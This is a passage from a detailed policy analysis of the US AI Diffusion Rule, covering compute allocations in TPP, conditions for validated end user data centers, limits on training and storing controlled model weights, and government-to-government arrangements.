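The sites planned for 2026 show how large the gap could become. Meta, for example, announced that it would start operating a data center of about one gigawatt that year. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B200 need very roughly 2 kilowatts each, including their share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt could power about 500,000 of them. At 36,000 TPP per chip, that is 18 billion TPP, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents.

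The national VEU limit for the end of 2026 would have been about a quarter of the planned site's computing power, and the country allocation between 4 and 5 percent. The site could in theory complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in under two weeks, though its owner might use much of it to serve customers. The estimate of power per chip could easily be off by a fifth, but the site would still have more than three times the computing power that the schedule implies for a leading cluster in 2026. A Tier 2 company at its limit would have been more than 12 months behind unless BIS had raised the figures.

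BIS could have adjusted the allocations at its annual review, but it had published the three-year schedule to make the rule predictable for industry. Companies planning data centers need to know their limits years in advance. Keeping those limits one generation behind the leading developers conflicts with that need, because BIS would have to change them whenever the developers built faster or slower than expected.

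### What a fixed limit does as chips improve

Because BIS set the limits in TPP, a buyer could have bought fewer chips as each chip became faster, but the same total computing power. The country allocation was enough for about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of the faster B200s. The largest national VEU limit was enough for 320,000 H100s or about 141,000 B200s.

If the rule had instead limited the number of chips, a country allowed to import 50,000 would have bought the fastest available, and its computing power would have more than doubled between the H100 and the B200 without any decision by BIS. TPP was the better unit for controlling computing power, but it put Tier 2 buyers at a disadvantage because their allocation stayed constant while leading developers elsewhere bought more and faster chips each year.

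However, TPP measures peak speed and not memory, so chips that used the same amount of quota could differ in usefulness. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A buyer short of quota would have preferred the H200 because it can run large models more efficiently and used no more quota.

Some newer chips would have used up more of an allocation for the same 16-bit computing power, because the rule counts a chip's highest TPP at any bit length. Nvidia rates the version of its Blackwell Ultra chip used in its largest systems at about 15,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives 60,000 TPP. On 16-bit numbers the same chip reaches about 2,500 trillion, which would give only 40,000. A country that used its whole allocation on these chips could buy about 13,000 of them and would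 get only two-thirds of the 16-bit computing power it could have had from H100s. This would have limited companies training with 16-bit numbers, but the chip would still have been a good use of quota for those running finished models with 4-bit numbers.

Better training methods, however, let developers do more with the same computing power. If developers can reach the same performance with half the operations, 790 million TPP can produce a model that previously needed twice as much computing power. Neither the chip quotas nor the TPP formula accounted for this. Under a fixed TPP limit, a Tier 2 developer could therefore fall further behind the leading companies each year and still, by the end of 2027, train a model more capable than any that existed when BIS published the rule.

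## What data center owners had to accept to become validated end users

BIS offered a Tier 2 company far more chips as a validated end user (VEU) than as an ordinary licence applicant. In return, it wanted considerable say over how the company ran its business. Its 19 conditions, listed in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the regulations, covered investors, suppliers, staff, buildings and customers.

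### From factories in China to data centers

BIS first opened the VEU program to data centers through Data Center VEU, which took effect on 2 October 2024. Since 2007, BIS had used the program to let approved sites in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The approved companies in China included subsidiaries of the American firms AMD and Applied Materials.

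BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) says the change would give companies easier access to American equipment "in return for their commitment to fulfill U.S. national security requirements." Few companies had a reason to apply at first, because exports to most countries did not yet need a licence and data centers in the arms-embargoed countries were not eligible. BIS expected ten applications, according to the text of the rule in the Federal Register (2024).

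A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vetted each applicant. The company had to list its customers, describe its security and its network, and explain how much computing power each of its uses required. Its government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology. If the committee agreed, BIS sent the company a letter with conditions tailored to the site's risks.

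Three months later, BIS published a standard list of conditions in the Diffusion Rule, so that companies could see in advance what approval would require. It also split validated end user status into a universal and a national version.

At the same time, BIS stopped asking companies how they used their chips. The October rule had required a validated owner to report twice a year what it and each of its customers were using its computing power for. In January BIS dropped that requirement and kept only a list of customers, which national VEUs had to provide but universal ones did not. This spared cloud companies a difficult report, because they often do not know what their customers compute, but BIS lost the report most likely to reveal a forbidden use.

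### Universal and national status

The applicant was the company that owned the chips, which is often not the company that owns the building or runs the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its public guidance that different companies may provide a data center's building, guards, hardware and cybersecurity. If the chip owner could not meet every condition alone, it had to name the other companies involved and obtain their written commitments. An operator separate from the owner needed its own validated end user status.

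| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could apply | Companies based in Tier 1 | Companies based in Tier 1 or Tier 2 |
| Where it applied | Many countries under one authorisation | One country per authorisation |
| Time for review | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" | No deadline in the provisions on national applications |
| Conditions beyond the standard list | None for the original approval | Possible, depending on the country |
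| Host government's assurances | Not part of the application | BIS could seek them before approval |
| Customer list | Not required | With the application and every six months |
| Proof of where the chips were | Not required | An explanation in the application |
| Limit on quantity | A share of the company's worldwide computing power | A fixed ceiling in each country |

An American cloud company seeking universal status would have sent BIS a list of the items it wanted and evidence that it could meet the conditions. It would also have certified that it would follow them. The three conditions that required the most work (data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting) had a later deadline of 15 January 2026. After approving the company, BIS would have sent it a letter to show to suppliers and added its name to a public list in the regulations. Nvidia or a server maker could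 then have shipped chips to the company's approved sites without a licence.

The company had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to each new data center. This would probably have caused little delay, since a large data center usually takes longer than six months to build. However, BIS kept the right to add conditions or require licences when a universal VEU expanded into a new country, such as Kazakhstan, even if it had first approved the company on the standard terms.

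A Malaysian company seeking national status would have faced a longer and less predictable process. It would have had to disclose current and potential customers, and BIS could have set extra requirements because of its location. If BIS had turned it down, the company could still have applied for ordinary licences.

### Investors, suppliers and staff

A VEU could have no ties, including joint research, to "military end users" or military-intelligence organisations. Unlike most of the other conditions, this one named no countries. BIS took the definition of a military end user from a section of the regulations aimed mainly at China and a few other states, but the definition covers armed forces in general. Read literally, the condition would have disqualified a French cloud company for doing research with the French army. BIS can hardly have intended that, since several large American cloud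 companies work for the Pentagon.

US rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict Americans from investing in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain kinds of AI. BIS required every VEU and its parent companies and subsidiaries to follow those rules as if they were American. A Singaporean cloud company could therefore have broken its VEU conditions because its parent bought a stake in a Chinese chip startup, even if Singapore's law allowed the purchase.

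VEUs also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This would have excluded Huawei's AI chips and much of its networking equipment. VEUs could not depend on equipment or services that the US telecommunications regulator had listed as security risks either. A data center in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, where Huawei is a common supplier, might have had to replace working hardware to comply.

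The rule did not ban investors from these countries outright, but the company had to report them, and BIS would judge whether they had influence over it. If the company's shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange, it could leave out holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is 0.0001 percent. Companies that size often cannot identify such small shareholders, because brokers and funds hold the shares for those investors.

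BIS also barred some staff from entering the data center unescorted. The ban covered anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of an arms-embargoed country, or for a company on the main US export blacklist. Former employees of other companies from those countries needed extra vetting. A former Huawei engineer could not enter unescorted, but a former engineer at an unlisted Chinese company might be allowed to after vetting. Lebanon is in the same country group as China, so the wording also barred former teachers at Lebanese state schools from entering unescorted.

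Some of these conditions protected the chips directly. Staff vetting makes theft harder, and replacing suspect network equipment may make spying harder. The investment rule did much less for data center security. It would mainly have made foreign companies side with the United States in its technology rivalry with China. For a company with Chinese partners, it might have been the most expensive condition.

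### The security of the data center

BIS based its security standard on FedRAMP, the program through which the US government approves cloud services for federal agencies. A VEU had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the level for data whose loss could cause severe harm. FedRAMP High has roughly 400 controls, including rules on who can log in, how quickly staff fix known weaknesses and what happens after a break-in. BIS added nine controls of its own.

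An outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The assessor had to be accredited by the US government and to have certified a FedRAMP High cloud service before. The largest American cloud companies had an advantage because their US services already had FedRAMP High approval. A Polish or Malaysian company would probably have started without this approval and competed for the time of a small group of mostly American assessors.

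Server rooms could have no windows, and guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intruder alarm with a 15-minute response time. The owner needed hardware and software to detect tampering, a secure chain of custody for shipments, and a verifiable way to dispose of old chips. If someone stole chips in transit, the owner had to tell BIS within 30 days. The owner also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, potentially including the host government, though a private company can do little to stop a government that uses force.

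Validated end users had to accept separate conditions on training the most advanced models and storing their weights. A broad human rights condition also required them to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance, abusive collection of genetic data or other repression.

### Where a universal VEU could build

A universal validated end user could place at most 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS measured these shares in total processing performance and counted every controlled chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

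An American company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across all of Tier 2. It would need at least four countries to reach 250,000, since three at the 7 percent limit would hold only 210,000. The company could then put another 250,000 in the 18 partner countries before reaching the 50 percent limit. A Japanese company of the same size would face the same Tier 2 limits but could keep the rest in Japan or France.

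These percentages favoured the largest companies. For every chip in Malaysia, a universal VEU had to own about 13 elsewhere, so a company that wanted 80,000 H100s there needed about 1.14 million worldwide. A company with 20,000 worldwide could put only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than the 1,700 that any buyer could import each year under the exception for small orders.

For many Tier 1 companies, national status would have allowed more chips in a single country. A national VEU could have had 270,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2026. A universal VEU would have needed about 3.9 million worldwide to match that under the 7 percent limit. The American company with 1 million could have nearly quadrupled its Malaysian limit by choosing national status, but it would have had to provide customer lists and proof of location, and perhaps wait for Malaysia's government to reach an arrangement with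 Washington. BIS probably expected most large companies to prefer the speed and flexibility of a single approval.

Percentage limits had a clear advantage over the fixed ceilings for national VEUs because BIS did not have to forecast how fast the industry would grow. If a company doubled its computing power at home, it could also double its computing power in Malaysia without changing the proportion in Tier 2.

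The limits applied only to chips a company owned. An American company that had reached 7 percent in Malaysia could still rent chips there from a national VEU, and those would count toward the national VEU's ceiling instead. BIS also measured the 50 percent limit only on the twice-yearly reporting dates, so a company could install chips abroad first and catch up at home a few months later.

### What the checks could detect and miss

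BIS would have learned most of what it knew about a VEU from the company itself. The main report was a count of controlled chips every six months, including any that had failed, gone missing or changed hands. AGORA's copy of the rule gives two sets of deadlines for these reports, 15 January and 15 July in one provision and 1 February and 1 August in another. One clause of the reporting condition, read literally, requires companies to report the chips installed at each site only for sites in Tier 1 countries, where BIS had the least reason to worry. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the same condition begins by requiring a complete account of every facility.

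A false count would have been risky because BIS could compare it with other records. American exporters file information on their shipments, and the filing system gained separate codes for universal and national VEUs, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). Foreign companies that re-exported chips to a VEU also had to report the quantities. If suppliers had shipped 100,000 chips and the owner reported 90,000, BIS would have had reason to ask about the other 10,000.

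The weak point was that owners could overstate how many chips had broken. An owner with 100,000 chips and a real failure rate of 3 percent a year could report 4 percent and sell the extra 1,000. BIS would have had to inspect disposal records or track serial numbers to catch this, because 1,000 missing chips, though useful to a smuggler, would be hard to notice in a large data center.

VEUs had to open their records and facilities to BIS, so inspectors could match serial numbers against a list. But BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and they were responsible for every kind of controlled product. They could perhaps have visited each large VEU site once a year, which is much easier than checking thousands of small buyers. Inspectors would notice missing racks, but they would learn little about what the remaining ones had computed since the last visit.

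National VEUs also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS gave the example of ping times, the delay before a machine answers a message from a secure server nearby. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

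If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than it is because the signal can't travel faster than light.

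The method works only if the chip itself replies. Otherwise an owner could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in its place. Preventing this requires a secret key inside each chip that the owner cannot copy. Ping times also cannot distinguish between some neighbouring countries. Singapore is only about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a 5-millisecond reply could come from either country. BIS did not specify how often to test, how accurate the test had to be or how to authenticate a chip, and asked only for "an overview of the applicant's ability" to do it.

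Even perfect proof of where chips were located would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting time on chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this rental business grew in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips. The VEU conditions barred these customers from training the most advanced models and barred service to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, but they did not prohibit renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company that wanted to run a finished model.

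Customer lists were the main check on renting, but they would have revealed a well-known Chinese company only if it rented in its own name, not through a new subsidiary in Dubai or a reseller in Singapore. Universal VEUs did not have to submit a list. They did have to keep usage logs and give BIS their compliance records on request, so BIS could have examined the evidence once a tip made it suspicious.

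The annual security assessment would have been good at finding poor passwords, missing cameras and unlocked doors. But it was meant to protect an honest owner from thieves, and a dishonest owner could pass it. The human rights condition was the easiest for a dishonest owner to evade, because cloud companies usually promise their customers privacy and the computation behind a surveillance system looks much like that behind a shop's security cameras.

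### What revocation could do

If a VEU broke its conditions, BIS could withdraw its status in one country or worldwide, refuse it licences and seek other penalties under US law. BIS had already removed companies from the older VEU list in December 2024, in its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*.

Revoking an owner's status would have stopped new shipments, but the 19 conditions gave BIS no right to take back chips already installed and no way to switch them off. An owner that lost its status early in 2027 could have kept as many as 320,000 H100s running and finished a large training run before its next half-yearly report.

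The threat would still have worried most companies. An American cloud company risked losing easy access to every Tier 2 country over a breach in one of them, and US courts had jurisdiction over its assets and managers. A company in Kazakhstan with no American business had less to fear from US courts. But it would have wanted spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips, since its existing chips would be out of date within several years. Revocation was therefore a serious penalty for a company that planned to keep growing, but a weak one for a company that wanted only one large cluster for one purpose.

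BIS later claimed more direct power over installed chips. Under its November 2026 rule on remote access, a foreign data center that starts giving Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power needs authorisation, even for chips it already has (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). In January 2025, BIS still followed its earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export. The conditions that companies accepted in exchange for VEU status gave it a way to limit how installed chips were used despite that advice.

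The conditions could probably also have lapsed without anyone cheating. Under a clause carried over from the October 2024 rule in the Federal Register, a VEU is no longer bound by the conditions attached to an item once that item stops needing a licence for the country concerned. If the clause covered the conditions in Supplement No. 10, which seems likely, a Polish company could have installed 100,000 chips under those strict conditions in 2025 and been free of them after BIS repealed the worldwide licence requirement.

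No company appears to have obtained either status. Before the compliance date, a data center owner in Poland or Malaysia could still buy chips without a licence and had little to gain from hurrying through a demanding application. BIS abandoned the rule before that date arrived. Owners had stronger reasons to apply in places such as the United Arab Emirates, where exporters already needed licences. The conditions were still in the regulations as of 26 August 2026, when CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* was last checked for changes.

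## The limits on training advanced models and moving their weights

Only one of the 19 VEU conditions directly limited which AI models a company could develop. Under paragraph 7 of Supplement No. 10, a VEU could not "train an AI model specified in ECCN 4E091, in whole or in part" outside Tier 1 unless BIS gave permission. It also could not rent computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside Tier 1, wherever the chips were. ECCN 4E091 is the export control classification number BIS created for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

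In the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, the ban applies to the VEU and all its parents and subsidiaries, regardless of which chips they use. A Malaysian company that accepted VEU status for a new data center would have had to follow paragraph 7 in its older data centers too, even on chips it had bought years earlier. The words "in whole or in part" meant that a company could not avoid the ban by doing half of a training run in Malaysia and the other half in Japan.

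A VEU could still fine-tune a controlled model (train a finished model further for a particular purpose) if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. It could also run finished models for customers, rent out chips for that purpose, and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. BIS promised not to prohibit these services unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. This mattered to data center owners because most would have earned their money by serving customers rather than by training models.

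### Why BIS controlled weights as well as chips

The code and general design of an AI model are often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with tasks such as making a biological weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do, because the weights can be copied and sent anywhere.

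BIS controlled possession of the weights but placed no new restrictions on using the models through an API, because API access carries less risk. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse dangerous requests or cut off a customer. A company in Vietnam, for example, could have used the best American model on the day of its release without being allowed a copy of the weights.

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. This requirement could not stop a company from training a model, because export law mostly governs the movement of goods and technology from one place or person to another. A Malaysian company that trains a model and runs it in the same data center has exported nothing. To limit training, BIS needed a promise from the company, which paragraph 7 contained.

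### Which models the limits covered

BIS defined controlled weights by the computation used to train the model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It chose this measure because, for a given design, models trained with more computation generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available. It decided against a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

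The count included later training such as fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data. This distinction is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which became a much larger part of training during 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Writing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights. Both would naturally count, but a developer just over the threshold could have argued that producing the attempts was data collection.

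Published weights were exempt, however much computation was used to train them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that published software and technology are not subject to the export regulations. BIS also defended the exemption by saying that it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, independent researchers use open models to study safety, and small companies have built many of the best translation tools on them.

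The exemption had a consequence for unpublished models. If anyone can download a capable model for free, nobody has much reason to steal a weaker one, so BIS also exempted unpublished models that fell behind the best published one. The resulting test was:

controlled if the weights are unpublished and training operations ≥ the larger of 10^26 and N

Here N is the number of operations needed to train a model that matches the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". BIS did not name the benchmarks. A developer could classify its own model, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

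### How open models would have moved the threshold

The value of N depends on whose training methods one assumes, because two developers can reach the same performance with very different amounts of computation. This became a practical problem five days after BIS published the rule, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model.

The table gives rough estimates of the computation used to train some of the main open models. They use the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per training token. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning, for which developers rarely publish figures.

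| Open model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
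| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The models from 2025 and 2026 were much more capable than Llama 3.1, but their developers used about a tenth as much computation. If N is the smallest number of operations known to be enough, none of these models would have changed the threshold. GLM-5 would have put N at about 7 × 10^24, leaving the threshold at 10^26.

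In the preamble, though, BIS described the exemption as covering unpublished models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which suggests comparing models by capability rather than by the computation used to train them. In November 2025 Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built on Kimi K2. It scored about as well on some composite benchmark rankings as xAI's Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train. On that reading, an unpublished model slightly weaker than Kimi K2 Thinking would have been exempt even if its developer had used as much computation as xAI. For a developer with xAI's methods, the threshold would have risen roughly fivefold in ten months.

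The values of N under these two interpretations differ by a factor of more than 100. The wording of the regulation does not clearly favour either, since "the number needed" could mean the number needed by the most efficient developer or by the developer classifying its model. A company classifying its own model would have preferred the more generous interpretation. BIS's stated reason for the exemption also supports that interpretation, because a model's value to a thief depends on how capable it is, not on how efficiently it was trained.

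Paragraph 7 referred to item 4E091, so the training limit would have moved with the threshold. All the open models from 2025 and 2026 in the table came from Chinese companies. If capability was the test, each major Chinese release could have loosened the American limit on what companies in Malaysia or Brazil could train. Loosening the threshold in response to open models is reasonable for guarding weights, but it makes less sense for limiting development, because a company that trains a model at 5 × 10^26 operations also gains the staff and experience to train a larger one, which it could not get by downloading Kimi K2.

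If the threshold had stayed at 10^26 operations, it would have fallen steadily further behind frontier training runs. A national VEU with its full quota for 2027 could have reached 10^26 operations in about nine days. It would then have had to stop or ask BIS for permission to continue, and BIS had not published criteria for granting permission. The company could have trained many smaller models or served customers for the rest of the year, but it could not have used its cluster for training runs as large as those of leading developers.

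BIS also let developers train a published model further without bringing the result under control, as long as they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher. This allowance would rarely have mattered for the models in the table. A company starting from GLM-5, for example, could add about 9.3 × 10^25 operations before the total reached 10^26. The allowance would have become important only once someone published a model trained with close to 10^26 operations or more.

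### Storing and sending controlled weights

Under paragraph 8, a VEU could keep controlled weights in Tier 1 countries. It could also keep them in Tier 2 countries, but only in a facility that a Tier 1 company owned or operated and that met the rule's main security conditions. An American cloud company could therefore have stored an American model in its own data center in São Paulo to serve Brazilian customers faster, but not in a data center that a Brazilian company owned and ran, even if that company was a VEU with identical security.

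The licence exception for Tier 1 set nearly the same limit for companies that were not VEUs. They could send controlled weights without a licence to any country outside Tier 3 if the recipient was based in Tier 1 and stored them securely. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for recipients based outside Tier 1. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) has identical entries for Tier 2 and Tier 3 in its table on the treatment of weights. BIS treated Poland and China almost alike for the weights of the best models, though it treated them very differently for chips.

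Facilities holding controlled weights had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. If a thief could have extracted the weights through some connection within six months, the owner had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the critical rate is:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

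A chatbot writing 50 tokens per second to one user sends about 200 bytes per second, so a service with a little over 300 simultaneous users would exceed that rate. Nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow API. But most already worked that way, so the requirement would mainly have affected the internal connections engineers used to move whole copies of a model.

BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad. A new foreign direct product rule covered controlled weights produced anywhere on chips subject to US export law, even if the developer finished the training on other chips. Gibson Dunn calls the scope "breathtaking" and expects few unpublished models to fall outside it. That is fair for models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is an overstatement for models in general, since the great majority were far below the threshold.

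The firm also doubts that BIS could have enforced the rule abroad, because foreign developers might not have known about it or might have refused to apply for American licences. This seems right, since a Brazilian company could have sent a model's weights to Argentina without any American learning of it. The rule would have worked best against companies that needed more American chips and did not want to risk losing access to them.

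### What a Tier 2 developer could have done

Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a national model, mainly in Portuguese, with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold was still 10^26. It could have bought chips in small orders or under licence, become a national VEU, or rented computing power.

For small orders, the company would have had to promise little more than not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses. Its certificate did not mention training. The only real obstacle was the number of chips, since the run would take more than nine years on 1,700 H100s. Other Brazilian companies could each have imported 1,700 chips, under certificates that also did not mention training, and rented them to the developer. To train one model efficiently, they would have had to put the chips in one place, which BIS might well have treated as evasion.

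With a licence, the company could have obtained many more chips. If it had received Brazil's whole allocation of 50,000 H100s, it could have finished the run in about four months. The rule attached no standard condition on training to licensed chips, though BIS could have added one to an individual licence. BIS apparently relied on the size of the allocation to keep these buyers from training frontier models, but 50,000 chips were enough to train one in 2025.

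The company would then have faced the limits on moving its weights. It could have run the model in its own data center and sold access. But giving a copy to a Brazilian ministry or university would have required an American licence, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it, because the recipient was based outside Tier 1. Sending the same weights to a German company would have needed no licence if the storage was secure. The Brazilian company could also have published the weights, which would have removed them from control. This was the only way it could have given its own government a copy without a licence, but it would also have made the weights available to everyone, including the Chinese military.

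As a national VEU, the company could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. In exchange, it would have accepted paragraph 7 and could no longer have trained its model in Brazil without permission. Paragraph 7 applied to the whole company, so the restriction would have covered even chips it had already bought under licence. VEU status suited companies that wanted to serve customers, but a company that cared only about training one very large model would have done better with 50,000 licensed chips than with 100,000 as a VEU.

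The wording of paragraph 7 still left a VEU some room:

- **Training in Tier 1.** The limit on a VEU's own training applied only to locations outside Tier 1. The Brazilian company could have obtained national VEU status in Germany, trained the model on its own chips in Frankfurt, and served Brazil through an API. BIS may have intended this, since it wanted the largest clusters to be in countries it trusted.
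- **Sister companies.** Paragraph 7 covered a VEU's parents and subsidiaries but did not mention other subsidiaries of the same parent. Elsewhere in the rule BIS did mention them, in the exception for chip manufacturing. A holding company could have put its VEU business in one subsidiary and its training in another, with separately licensed chips, and argued that the second was free to train. BIS would probably have disagreed.
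- **Publication.** The VEU conditions end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." A company that planned to publish its model might have claimed that paragraph 7 did not apply to the training either. The weaker claim, that BIS could not stop it from publishing a model it had lawfully trained, fits the wording better.

Renting would have saved the company the cost of a data center, but what it could rent depended on who owned the chips and how the owner had obtained them.

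| Owner of the chips | Limit on renting them to the Brazilian company for this run |
| --- | --- |
| A VEU, in any country | Prohibited without BIS permission |
| A German company that bought under the Tier 1 exception | Prohibited by its certification without BIS permission |
| An American company without VEU status, with chips in the United States | No promise, but a warning sign to investigate |
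| A German company using chips it bought before the exception existed | No promise in the certification for those chips |
| A Brazilian company with chips from small orders or a licence | No standard promise |

The German company's certification covered only chips it received under the exception, so BIS could not rely on it for the many chips already in Tier 1 data centers. BIS also worded the certification inconsistently. In the preamble, the owner promises not to provide access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, while in the regulation it promises not to provide access "for training" one. Under the preamble's wording, a developer that divided its training run among four German owners could have told each owner that the access it provided was not sufficient to train the model. That argument fails under the regulation's wording if the owner knows what the run is for.

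American companies that bought chips in the US signed no certification, because the chips had not been exported. BIS instead added a "red flag", a warning sign in its guidance to exporters, that applied when a cloud provider helped a company based outside Tier 1 train a controlled model. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding an illegal export.

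However, the warning was about exporting the model, so the Brazilian company could have kept it in the United States and served its customers in Brazil through an API. Its engineers would have had difficulty working with the weights even in an American office, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and BIS exempted only permanent employees of companies based in Tier 1. The largest American cloud companies would probably have become VEUs, in which case paragraph 7 would have barred them from renting the company chips for the training run. The gap in the rule was therefore mostly at smaller providers, few of which had enough chips for the run.

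The Brazilian company could have avoided nearly all of these problems by choosing a smaller project. As a national VEU in early 2026, it could have downloaded GLM-5 and trained it further in Portuguese for about three weeks, using 9 × 10^25 operations, without reaching the threshold. It could also have asked an American VEU to fine-tune a controlled American model in São Paulo. If that model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the 25 percent allowance would have permitted another 1.25 × 10^26, which is above the threshold for a model trained from scratch. But the American company would have kept the weights, and Brazil would have depended on it for access. The training limit was a much more serious constraint for a company that wanted to own a frontier model than for one that only wanted a model that was good at Portuguese.

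### A limit on companies and not on states

Only companies made promises about training under the rule. Paragraph 7 bound VEUs, the certification bound Tier 1 chip owners, and the red flag addressed cloud providers. None required the Brazilian government to prevent anyone else in Brazil from training a controlled model. A state-owned VEU would have been a partial exception, since paragraph 7 covered parent entities. If a national investment fund owned the VEU, the fund would presumably have had to comply too, but the ministry overseeing the fund probably would not have counted as a parent.

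Brazil could therefore have had both the chips and a national model. Its cloud companies could have become national VEUs, accepted paragraph 7 and served the country's businesses with hundreds of thousands of chips. That would have used none of the country allocation, so a separate state laboratory could have applied for all of it under licence and trained the model without any company breaking its commitments. BIS could have refused the laboratory's licence despite the presumption of approval, or made it conditional on a training limit, but it had not written either policy into the rule.

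## What governments were asked to promise, and whether it was a bargain

Governments could make promises of their own in only one part of the rule, its provision for government-to-government arrangements. A Tier 2 government could assure the United States that it would protect advanced chips, and BIS could then raise that country's allocation.

### The terms of an arrangement

The Biden administration described the promise in two ways. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only a commitment to protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The White House fact sheet describes governments aligning their efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, and presents the arrangements as a way to build shared values on the development and use of AI.

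The rule's provisions on assurances do not mention clean energy, which could have been an expensive demand. With cooling and networking, 100,000 H100s need very roughly 140 megawatts, and a small country might have had to build new power plants to supply that from clean sources. Neither document gives a model text, so a government could not tell whether it would have to copy the American control list, share customs records or remove Chinese equipment from its networks.

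The size of the reward was also unspecified. BIS could raise an allocation by "up to 100%", which would bring it to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. But BIS published no scale showing what a government would have to do to get a 20 percent increase or the full 100 percent.

The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations, but a company could prompt them. BIS told exporters who wanted to exceed a country's allocation to say so in their licence applications and to name the foreign officials the US government should contact. A server maker with a large order from Chile, for example, could have prompted talks between the US and Chilean governments.

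An arrangement could also affect whether companies became national validated end users (VEUs), but the regulations are inconsistent on this point. In AGORA's copy, section 748.15 provides that assurances from the host government "may be sought" before BIS grants national status. Paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10 makes a Tier 2 company eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its government and the United States. The fact sheet describes national VEU status without mentioning an arrangement.

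The two provisions can be reconciled if they cover different companies. An American company seeking national VEU status in Malaysia is based in Tier 1, so paragraph 12 does not require an arrangement, though BIS may ask Malaysia for assurances. A Malaysian company seeking the same status needs its government to have an arrangement already. This is probably the best reading, but it oddly means that if Malaysia has no arrangement, an American company could become a national VEU there while an equally secure Malaysian company could not.

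How much a government could gain by signing depends on whether the wording is "may" or "must". If arrangements were optional for national VEUs, a government could gain at most another 50,000 H100s by signing. If they were required, signing also allowed each approved local company to install up to 320,000 by 2027. Three such companies could have had 960,000 between them, almost 20 times the extra 50,000.

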